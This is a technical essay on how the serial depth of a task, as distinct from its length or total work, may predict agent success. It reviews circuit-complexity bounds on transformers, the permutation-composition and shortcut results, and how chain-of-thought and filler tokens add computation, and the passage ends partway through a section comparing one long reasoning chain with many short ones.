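# Serial computational depth as a predictor of which agentic tasks AI models can do

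## Length, work and depth of a task

The depth of a task is the number of steps in its longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its length is its total size, whether or not the steps depend on each other, and can be measured by the number of steps or the hours a skilled person would spend on it. Longer tasks are often deeper, but not always. Renaming four hundred photographs is a long task with almost no depth. Tracing a fault through a program can be quite short but still deep, because the programmer uses the result of each test to choose the next one.

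The distinction between length and depth may affect which tasks AI agents can do. An agent is a language model together with software that carries out its commands and returns the results, so that it can edit files, run programs or search the web over many rounds. Researchers usually describe what agents can do by the length of the tasks. A prominent measure is the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If a longer chain of dependent steps makes a task harder for an agent than other tasks of the same length, the agent might manage a week of shallow work and fail at an afternoon of deep work, and a single figure in hours would not show the difference. If it doesn't, forecasters can leave depth out.

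METR does not count the shallowest work as a long task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. But a task's length in hours still does not measure how much of the work must be done in sequence and how much could be done in parallel.

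### A task as a graph of dependent steps

The operations in a task form a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from one operation to another whenever the second needs the result of the first. The graph has no cycles because no operation can depend on its own result. The work W of the task is the total number of operations, and the depth D is the number of operations on the longest path along the arrows. Both quantities come from parallel computing, where Guy Blelloch's 1996 article *Programming Parallel Algorithms* used them to describe how fast a job could run on many processors.

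Some researchers now represent agent tasks with the same kind of graph. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generate tasks from a hidden graph of functions and can set the graph's size and depth separately. The agent has to find the sequence of function calls that produces a target value. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) instead uses the graph to represent records of tool use, and reports the longest dependency chain and the total number of dependencies in each record.

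Work and depth together fix, to within a factor of two, how long a job takes. Suppose every operation takes one unit of time and p workers share the job. With sensible scheduling, the total time T satisfies

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D.

The lower bound holds however the work is scheduled. The workers complete at most p operations per unit of time, so they need at least W/p units, and a chain of D dependent operations takes at least D units with any number of workers. The upper bound holds if no worker sits idle while an operation is ready to start. Chen (2025) gives a short proof in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT. In each unit of time, either every worker is busy or at least one is idle. The workers complete p operations in each fully busy unit, so there are at most W/p of these. When a worker is idle, the others must be running every operation that is ready, including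 the first one on each of the longest remaining chains. This shortens all of those chains by one step, which can happen at most D times. The total is therefore at most W/p + D units.

Take two tasks in which every operation takes a minute. In the first, a worker converts twelve files to another format, and no conversion depends on any other. In the second, the worker follows twelve clues, each of which reveals where the next one is.

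| Task | W | D | Time, one worker | Time, four workers | Bounds for four workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve file conversions | 12 | 1 | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 ≤ T ≤ 4 |
| Twelve clues | 12 | 12 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 ≤ T ≤ 15 |

One worker takes twelve minutes to do either task. Four workers can finish the conversions in three minutes, but the clue hunt still takes twelve because three of them have nothing to do. METR obtains most of its task lengths by timing a single person, which cannot distinguish the two tasks.

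*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to draw the same contrast between "wide" and "deep" problems. In a set of easy puzzles, a solver can fill many blanks independently, whereas in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. The easy set and the hard puzzle may require the same total computation, but extra processors speed up only the easy set.

The graph describes one method of doing a task, and a task may allow several methods. Adding sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions. With a running total, each addition depends on the one before, so the longest chain is fifteen. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the pair totals in pairs, and so on, also takes fifteen additions, but the longest chain is only four. The depth of a task therefore has to be the smallest depth that any method achieves within some limit on the work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and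 Shah (2026) explain why the limit is necessary when they define depth for neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. A lookup table with the right output for every possible input can shorten a long calculation, but its size grows exponentially with the size of the input. The clue hunt has no equivalent of adding in pairs, because nobody can start on the seventh clue before the sixth has revealed where it is.

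### Where serial steps occur

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, working on the output of the layer below. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

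A forward pass has few serial steps because its layers run in sequence and their number is fixed when engineers design the model. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the pass as a computation of constant depth. A longer input increases the amount of computation done in parallel but not the number of layers.

A transformer can do more serial computation by writing out a chain of thought, which is reasoning it produces as tokens and reads back before it answers. He and colleagues point out that a chain of T tokens puts the input through T forward passes in sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the tokens as a working memory and as the only route by which information from a later layer can get back to an earlier one. A long enough serial calculation inside a transformer therefore has to go through written tokens at some point.

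A turn is one exchange in which the agent issues commands and the environment returns output. A task's interaction depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can choose its next commands only after reading the last output. Computational depth, by contrast, counts steps of calculation, whether they happen in the model or in a program the model has started.

A run is made up of turns, and each turn is made up of forward passes, so the available serial depth multiplies from one level to the next. Suppose a model with 60 layers writes 2,000 tokens in each of 40 turns. It can compute through 60 layers in sequence in one forward pass, 120,000 in a turn, and 4.8 million in the whole run. These figures are the maximum depth available, and a model that fills its reasoning with repetition uses little of it.

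The levels differ so much that a claim about one does not carry over to another without further argument. Liu and colleagues apply the limits they cite on transformers only to the architecture, meaning one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A model that runs the same architecture repeatedly, with a chain of thought, can solve problems beyond those limits. So a proof that no single pass can solve some problem does not by itself show that an agent will fail at it.

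A task's interaction depth can also differ from its computational depth, as the clue hunt shows. Suppose the twelve clues are text files on one computer, and each contains the location of the next. An agent can write a short loop that opens each file, reads the location and opens the next, all within a single turn. The computational depth is still twelve, but the interaction depth is one. If each file after the first is locked with a password that is the answer to a riddle in the previous file, the loop no longer works because it cannot solve riddles. The agent has to read each riddle before it can open the next file, so the interaction depth rises to twelve.

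Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, ran almost this experiment while choosing models for their measurements. They gave agents sets of ten independent steps, and also chains of ten steps in which each step needed the previous answer but all the instructions were in a plain file from the start. With at most three turns allowed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 runs across both kinds of task, because a script can do either. In a control task of six steps, they encrypted each step's instructions and data with the answer to the step before, and no model passed within three turns. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed every run even on the plain chains and the independent steps, because it worked through them one or two turns at a time. The number of turns an agent takes therefore depends partly on its habits and is a poor guide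 to the number it needs.

Interaction can also be deep when little computation is needed. For example, an agent may spend several turns waiting for a slow installation to finish and do almost no computation.

### What it would mean for depth to predict success

Agents do worse on tasks with longer chains. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents call tools on live servers, average accuracy across 24 models falls from 39% on tasks that need one or two tools to 23% with three or four, and to 13% with five or more. *DynamicMCPBench* attributes the drop to longer dependency chains. But a task with five tools also contains more work than a task with two, so these percentages alone cannot show whether the drop comes from the length of the chain or the amount of work.

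Work alone can produce a decline of this kind. Suppose an agent gets each operation right 95% of the time and must get all twelve right to pass. It passes the file conversions about 54% of the time (0.95¹²), and the clue hunt just as often, as long as it is no more likely to get a clue wrong than a conversion. The clue hunt would be harder only if the chain itself caused failures, perhaps because the agent runs out of serial steps or because a step that depends on earlier results is more error-prone than an independent one.

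So "depth predicts success" has to mean that depth adds information for someone who already knows the work or the length. In symbols, with S for success,

P(S | W, D) ≠ P(S | W),

and, if depth makes tasks harder, P(S | W, D) falls as D rises while W stays the same. The same test applies with human working time or the number of turns in place of W, and the answer may differ. People probably find long chains slow going as well, in which case human working time already reflects some of the difficulty and leaves less for depth to add.

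One way to run the test is to build tasks with equal work but different dependencies, which the separate settings of Maekawa and colleagues allow. The other is to control for work statistically in existing tasks. Huang and colleagues do this when they correlate interaction depth with the pass rates of other models, and find lower pass rates on deeper tasks.

A stricter version of the statistical test gives a much less encouraging result. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) first predicts whether an agent's run failed from its size alone, measured by the counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. It then adds four features of the dependency graph, including the longest chain, and measures how much they improve the prediction. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The graph features raised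 this score on three of six collections of runs, by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142, and lowered it slightly on the other three.

Even the gains are fragile, since the largest fell from 0.142 to −0.006 when Zhao gave the size-only model two more simple functions of run size. Zhao also rewired the graphs so that each step depended on as many earlier steps as before, but on different ones. A test could not distinguish the real graph's predictions from the rewired graph's in any of the six collections. This bears on depth fairly directly, because the rewiring can change only two of the four features, and the longest chain is one of them. The test is still narrow, because it uses a linear model and the graph's arrows record shared use of a file or database entry, which doesn't prove that one step relied on another.

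Zhao's graphs also describe agents' runs rather than the tasks themselves. A run can be deeper than its task if the agent makes mistakes and adds a long chain of repairs, or shallower if the agent gives up early. To forecast which tasks an agent can do, researchers need to establish the depth of each task itself before the agent tries it.

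## How much serial computation one pass through a transformer can do

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in one forward pass. Researchers can state this limit exactly using circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that can solve them. Most circuit complexity theorems about transformers describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't show whether the limit matters at the input lengths real models handle.

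### The complexity classes

A circuit is a directed acyclic graph of logic gates, much like the task graphs described earlier. Each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. As with tasks, a circuit's depth is the length of its longest path. Its size is the number of gates, which corresponds to a task's work. Each circuit handles inputs of a single length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

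In the three circuit classes below, circuit size can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. One simple program must also be able to generate the circuits for every input length. Without this condition, called uniformity, a circuit family could contain built-in answers to problems that no program can solve.

| Class | What solves the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two n-digit binary numbers |
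| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates, which test whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether most of n bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows as log n, with at most two inputs to a gate | Evaluating a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) |
| L | A program whose working memory grows as log n | Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network |
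| P | A program whose running time grows as a fixed power of n | Finding the output of a given circuit on a given input |

Every class contains the ones above it. TC0 is known to be larger than AC0, because no AC0 family can decide whether most of its input bits are 1. Mathematicians generally believe that each later class is also larger than the one before it, but none of these later steps has been proved. Even whether TC0 equals P was an open question in August 2026, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

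Such statements now need a date because in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP is an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The result does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, the question that matters most for transformers.

### Why a fixed stack of layers stays inside TC0

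In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. They replaced each part of a layer with a small circuit and added up the depths.

At every layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each of the n input tokens. The proof assumes that each vector takes up c log n bits, for some constant c, which is enough to record a token's position or point to another token but too little to hold a copy of a long input. Any function of c log n bits can be computed by a circuit of depth 3, because there are only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs and the circuit can contain the complete table of answers. The first level consists of NOT gates, the second has one AND gate to detect each possible input, and the third has one OR gate per output bit, which combines the AND gates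 for the inputs where that bit is 1.

A layer first applies attention, which gives each token a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens, and then a small feedforward network, which works on each token separately. The circuit does this in five steps:

1. It computes a relevance score for every pair of tokens. Each score depends on two vectors, so a table of depth 3 gives it, and all the pairs run in parallel.
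2. For each token, it adds up the n scores. Call the depth of this addition a.
3. It divides each score by that total and multiplies the result by the other token's vector. This is another table of depth 3.
4. It adds up the n weighted vectors, again at depth a.
5. It applies the feedforward network to the sum and the token's old vector, with a third table of depth 3.

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a. Models have several attention heads, which do the first four steps side by side and add no depth. Turning the input tokens into vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with k layers has a circuit of depth

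3 + (9 + 2a)k.

This is constant only if a is constant. Threshold gates can add n numbers in fewer than the log n levels needed to add them in pairs. To count the 1s among n bits, n gates test at the same time whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. If the tests up to 37 succeed and the test for 38 fails, the count is 37, and a few more gates write that in binary. Adding n whole numbers takes a fixed number of further steps.

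A longer input adds tokens, pairs and table entries, which make the circuit wider. For an 80-layer model, the depth is 723 + 160a whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million.

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the TC0 limit still holds when the number of bits grows as any fixed power of n, even though a vector with more bits might carry more information from layer to layer. Tables of answers would be far too large at that precision, so the proof handles each arithmetic operation separately. A transformer adds, multiplies, divides, compares, and takes square roots and exponentials. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do each of these on such long numbers, and a fixed number of them in sequence still has constant depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the limit tightens to AC0 if the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows. A number with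 fixed precision cannot represent an equal share of attention among ever more tokens.

The bound is also close to exact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that transformers of constant depth can solve every problem in TC0 if their width can grow as a power of n. Some of these problems look serial. For example, Chiang lists multiplying n numbers among the operations that TC0 circuits can do, though it seems to require a running product.

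### Composing permutations of five objects

Combining permutations is probably harder than multiplying numbers, although the two tasks look similar. One example is finding the final arrangement of five cups in a row after a list of n shuffles, each of which rearranges the cups in one of the 120 possible ways. Combining the shuffles in order takes n − 1 steps, and each step uses the result of the one before.

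However, two shuffles in a row are always equivalent to a single shuffle. For example, swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third moves the first cup to third place and the other two one place to the left. Grouping the shuffles differently doesn't change the result, so a solver can combine them in neighbouring pairs, as with the addition of sixteen numbers. Reducing 1,024 shuffles to one takes 1,023 combinations either way, but repeated pairing cuts the depth from 1,023 to 10.

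This puts the task in NC1, because the number of levels grows as log n and each combination needs only a small circuit. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the task is complete for NC1, a result that Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. Completeness means that a simple conversion turns any problem in NC1 into a list of shuffles. So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compose lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1, which few theorists expect.

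Larger groups would reduce the number of levels but make the circuit prohibitively wide. To finish 1,024 shuffles in two levels, a circuit would have to combine 32 at a time. A table covering every sequence of 32 shuffles would need 120³² entries, more than 10⁶⁶.

### Shortcuts that training finds

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied a broader family of such tasks. An automaton has a finite set of states and moves to a new state after each input symbol. The five cups are an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. The model must give the state after every symbol in a sequence of length T. Liu and colleagues call a solution that uses far fewer than T layers a shortcut.

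The pairing method gives every automaton a shortcut with about log T layers, and many automata have one whose number of layers does not grow with T. For example, a single layer can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, because attention can count them and the feedforward network can check whether the count is odd. Whether a constant number of layers suffices depends on the automaton's algebra, which isn't always apparent from a task's wording. A constant number is enough for shuffles of four cups, which break down into a few simple counters, but not for shuffles of five, unless TC0 equals NC1.

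Shortcuts save layers by using more width. To combine two stretches of a sequence, the model has to represent how each stretch would change every possible starting state, because the actual starting state has not been computed yet. In the general construction by Liu and colleagues, the vector for each token grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the feedforward network grows in proportion to the square of that number. This is practical for 120 arrangements of cups. But a program with only 20 on/off variables has over a million states, so the feedforward network would need a width on the order of 10¹². The pairing method is therefore of little use for following an ordinary program unless the program has special structure.

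To see whether training finds shortcuts, the team trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the shuffles of five objects, some model got more than 99% of new sequences right. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they could not have memorised the answers. But these results are from the best of 20 training runs. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell over time.

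The solutions were also brittle. Models that learned to tell whether a sequence had an odd or even number of 1s, using sequences with equal chances of 0 and 1, did worse when the proportion of 1s changed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to counts of 1s that were rare in training, and found that accuracy varied with the count. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, made no errors in the same tests. So a model may handle a serial task in one pass on familiar inputs but fail on a slightly different version that requires no greater serial depth.

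### What a few more layers add

If the number of layers can grow slowly with the input, five cups are no longer a problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, gave constructions for transformers with about log n layers. One of them can follow any automaton through n symbols with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 shuffles this comes to 45 layers, and each doubling of the list adds four. In a second construction the model reuses one block of eight layers log₂ n times, so the same weights work for every length.

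The formula implies that the construction can handle any automaton for up to 64 symbols with 32 layers, and up to 262,144 with 80 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal give limits of 107 and about 440,000 because they leave out the rounding. By either limit, 80 layers could in principle follow a chain of hundreds of thousands of steps in one pass, provided the number of states is small.

They also consider how a model can find a path through a network of n points. The model first records which points have a direct connection, then which are within two steps of each other, then four, and so on, until it has covered the whole network. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. The larger figure is impractical because the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, about 10²⁸ for a network of that size. The construction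 also needs some attention heads that can read later tokens, which ordinary language models do not have.

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained models on shuffles of five objects, restricted to the 60 that result from an even number of swaps. These are as hard as the full set. The training data consisted of 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, and the team recorded the longest stretch over which the best model of each shape stayed at least 95% accurate. For models with 6 to 24 layers, all of width 512, the results fitted the line

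layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

with an r² of 0.93. By this line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. The general construction would need 25 and 41 layers for lists of those lengths, so the trained models did better than the theory guarantees. The construction shows that a certain number of layers is enough, but a particular automaton may need fewer.

Extra width helped much less. In 6-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to match the 24-layer model of width 512. This is some of the clearest evidence that serial depth limits a single pass separately from total computation, though it comes from models that only composed shuffles.

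### A lower bound without conjectures

The negative results described so far depend on the belief that TC0 is smaller than NC1. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved a limit without relying on that belief. Earlier work had done this only for one layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions once their domain is larger than the layer's parameter count.

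In Chen, Peng and Wu's task, the prompt contains k functions, written out as tables, followed by a query. The model finds a value in the first table, uses it and part of the query to choose an entry in the second, and continues to the last. The tables appear in the prompt in reverse order of use. In an ordinary language model, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so no token in the tables can use the query. Because the query determines which entries matter, the model cannot combine the tables in pairs in advance, as it can with shuffles. An encoder, a type of transformer in which every token can attend to the whole input, needs only about log k layers for the same task.

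Let M be the width of the model multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and let n be the length of the prompt. The theorem is that a transformer with k layers cannot compose k functions if

M ≤ n^(1/16^k).

A model with k + 1 layers can do the task even if M grows only as a power of log n.

The proof treats attention as communication between sections of the prompt. Each layer is one round of messages, and M limits the number of bits in a message. Chen and colleagues work through the layers one at a time to construct a large set of possible last tables that all lead to the same messages. Some of these tables require different answers, so the model must get at least one of them wrong. The argument requires that tokens cannot attend to later ones. A similar bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on TC0, where the best known lower bounds cannot rule out even a circuit the size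 of one attention layer.

Raising both sides of the condition to the power 16^k shows how long the prompt has to be:

n ≥ M^(16^k).

For a model with a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, M is 65,536. With one layer, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 65,536¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. With two layers, the minimum is about 10¹²³³ tokens, and with 32 layers, the minimum is a number with more than 10³⁹ digits. At a million tokens, the one-layer case covers only models with M below 2.4, which is too small for any useful model.

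This theorem predicts failure only on prompts too long for anyone to build, and it does not show that real models succeed on shorter ones. It is useful because it shows that some chains cannot be compressed below about one layer per step, at least for models of modest width.

### From theorem to prediction

The TC0 bound has the same difficulty with length, though it is harder to quantify. Membership in a complexity class depends only on behavior as n grows, and every problem is easy for circuits if n is capped. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may solve problems outside TC0 when n is small, and their later construction shows how large that n can be. If an 80-layer model loses track of the cups after 30 shuffles in a single pass, the TC0 bound cannot be the reason, because weights that would solve the task exist.

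The theorems also concern exact solutions. A problem is outside TC0 if every constant-depth family gets some inputs wrong, and those inputs might be so rare that no user would meet one. With shuffles, the errors can't be confined to rare inputs, because a hard list can be disguised as a random one. This is done by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, merging these with the shuffles on either side, and adding one more random shuffle at the end. The new list is completely random, but undoing the last shuffle in its answer gives the answer to the original list. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers got 60% of random lists right at every length, a majority vote over many disguised versions would solve every list, still at constant depth. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, accuracy on random lists must eventually fall below 60%, though the theorem doesn't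 establish at what length. No such argument is available for most other tasks.

It is also uncertain how much of a transformer's possible depth training will make usable. An impossibility result holds for all possible weights, so training can't get around it, but a construction shows only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find. The brittle shortcuts show that training can produce weights that work only for familiar inputs, and the experiments with 6 to 24 layers show that it can also do better than a general construction. Both findings come from small models trained on a single task. A language model uses the same layers for many tasks, and it needs some of those layers to interpret the text before it can start on the chain. Its usable depth on any one task is therefore probably well below what its layer count would allow, but the theorems cannot show by how much.

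The structure of a chain is more useful for forecasting than its class. If a model can combine the steps in pairs and there are few possible states, doubling the chain's length requires only a few more layers. But a step may need a whole layer when each one depends on something the model cannot prepare for. This suggests that one-pass accuracy should fall at much shorter lengths on the second kind of chain, which experimenters can test by giving a model both kinds at equal length.

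## How written reasoning adds serial computation

A transformer can exceed the serial limit of a single forward pass by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A result that first appears at layer 20 cannot reach layer 19 in the same pass, but if the model writes it as a token, the next pass reads it in at the first layer and every layer can use it. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the transformer's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

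Each token carries little information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most 17 bits, whereas a final vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Written reasoning therefore works best when each intermediate result fits into a few tokens.

### Tracking the cups token by token

The five cups from the last section are a good example because each of the 120 arrangements can have its own token. Suppose the cups start in the order ABCDE and the prompt lists four shuffles.

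| Pass | Last arrangement | Next shuffle | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | Swap the first and second cups | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | Swap the second and third cups | BCADE |
| 3 | BCADE | Move the last cup to the front | EBCAD |
| 4 | EBCAD | Swap the first and fourth cups | ABCED |

In each pass, attention finds the last arrangement and the next shuffle, and the feedforward network looks up the result. The lookup table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries however long the list is. Tracking a thousand shuffles takes a thousand passes, but no more layers than tracking four.

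Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written arrangements, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. With them, even shallow models did the task well. To check whether the written arrangements helped only by giving the models more to learn from in training, the team trained other models to output the running arrangement after every shuffle but did not feed it back to them as input. These models still could not do the task well. In another test, the models had to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. A single layer was enough once the model could write down each remainder.

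### What different numbers of tokens allow

Feng and colleagues proved a similar contrast for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, so that each number is one token. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answers directly at every problem size, even if its width grows as a fixed power of the size. But a transformer of constant width can write out the full solution, with five layers for expressions and four for equations. In experiments, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models that wrote out the steps learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs than those in training.

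Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, even if the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number and its width grows only as the logarithm of the input length. The model writes one token per gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, and the feedforward network computes the output. The circuit's description is stored in the position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position. Each input length may therefore need its own weights, so the theorem doesn't show that a single model can work at all lengths.

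Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave a construction that works at all lengths. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol is currently under the machine's head. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, it adds up all past head movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. The proof assumes an idealised transformer in which attention averages equally over the best-matching tokens, a token cannot attend to itself, and the model can normalise chosen parts of a vector separately.

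With numbers of about log n bits, the results for a fixed number of layers are as follows.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Any automaton, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

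The log n row shows no gain in this sense from a few extra passes, and Li and colleagues explain why. If the model can write only 20 tokens with two possible values each, there are about a million possible chains. A wide circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With 1,000 such tokens there are more than 10³⁰⁰ chains, too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal add that they know of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. But no real model is wide enough to check a million chains in one pass, so 20 tokens of written reasoning may still be very useful in practice.

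The theorem about circuits with T gates also shows why the number of tokens is a poor measure of depth. At one token per gate, a shallow circuit of 1,000 gates takes as many tokens as a deep circuit of the same size, so the token count tracks the work W rather than the depth D. A second theorem by Li and colleagues relates the token count more closely to depth. If the model's width can grow as a power of n, writing T tokens is exactly equivalent to a circuit of T + 1 large gates, each of which can perform any TC0 computation. Each token then adds one full parallel pass to the longest possible chain of dependent steps.

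### How many tokens a problem needs

Constructions show that a certain number of tokens is enough to solve a problem. Few known proofs show that a problem needs at least a certain number, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes. The main ones are in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one token. To tell whether n bits contain an odd number of 1s, to multiply, or to find a median, such a model must write a number of tokens proportional to n. To decide whether one point in a directed network without cycles can reach another, it must write a number proportional to E log V, where E is the number of connections and V the number of points. Since naming a point takes about log V bits, this is also roughly proportional to the size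 of the input.

These bounds are weaker evidence about real models than they seem. Ordinary attention can count 1s in a single layer, and multiplication is in TC0, so both problems need a long chain only because the attention is restricted. The bound for networks is more informative, because nobody knows a constant-depth method for the network problem.

The bounds on token count also don't measure serial depth. Combining bits in pairs gives the parity of 1,024 bits in ten levels, but a hard-attention model must write a number of tokens proportional to the number of bits, because each pass reads only a small part of the input.

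A proof that some problem needs far more than n tokens is probably a long way off. Transformers with a chain of thought can imitate Turing machines step by step, so a proof that a problem needs n² tokens would also show that a Turing machine needs about n² steps. Bavandpour and colleagues point out that such proofs have been extremely hard to find, even for problems that most theorists believe take exponential time.

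Models write more tokens than the minimum. Feng and colleagues' arithmetic format, for example, copies out the whole expression after every operation. An expression with k operations and no brackets has 2k + 1 tokens, and the lines after it have 2k − 1, 2k − 3 and so on down to 1, for a total of k². Twenty operations therefore take 400 tokens, most of which are copies, so the token count overestimates the length of the dependent chain by a factor of 20.

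### Tokens that carry no results

In the extreme case, a model writes or receives tokens with no content, such as a row of dots. Each dot gets its own column of vectors, which allows more computation. But the longest path from the question to the answer still runs through a single stack of layers, because no result returns to the first layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) therefore describes the computation added by such tokens as "wider" and the computation added by written reasoning as deeper.

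The extra width from dots can still be valuable. For example, a model checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero can use n³ dots to check a different triple at each one. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) generalises this to problems that search over k values at once, which take n^k dots, and reports that small transformers learned to solve such problems perfectly with dots and failed without them. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that if the number of dots can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

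Blank tokens make a useful control for experiments, since they separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of extra serial steps. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, sometimes after a stretch of filler such as "1 2 3 …". The main test set has 907 fairly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had these scores:

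| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45.2% |
| After counting to 300 | 51.0% |
| After counting to 3,000 | 50.2% |
| With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

Filler adds about 6 points and reasoning adds about 45. More filler doesn't close the gap, so the number of tokens alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The content of the filler hardly matters, since 300 words of dummy Latin also gave 51%. Repeating the problem five times helped about as much as filler. Repetition may help because the words of a second copy can attend to the whole of the first, including the question at its end.

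Not every model can use the extra tokens. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude 3 Opus was the first model to improve measurably, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic fell from 53% to 32% with filler, but rose to 68% when the prompt contained ten copies of the problem. A model has to learn how to use blank tokens, and training on ordinary text does little to teach this.

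### One long chain or many short ones

The same amount of written reasoning can also be deep or shallow, depending on how it is divided. A model might write 10,000 tokens as one chain, or as 100 separate chains of 100 tokens followed by a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a network problem. The model gets a list of connections in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination is connected to the start.

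Their first theorem assumes that TC0 does not contain all of L, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Under this assumption, one chain whose length is a fixed power of n can solve the problem by ordinary search, but a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does little better than random guessing. The short chains all run in parallel, and counting their votes takes only threshold gates, so the whole procedure is still a TC0 circuit.

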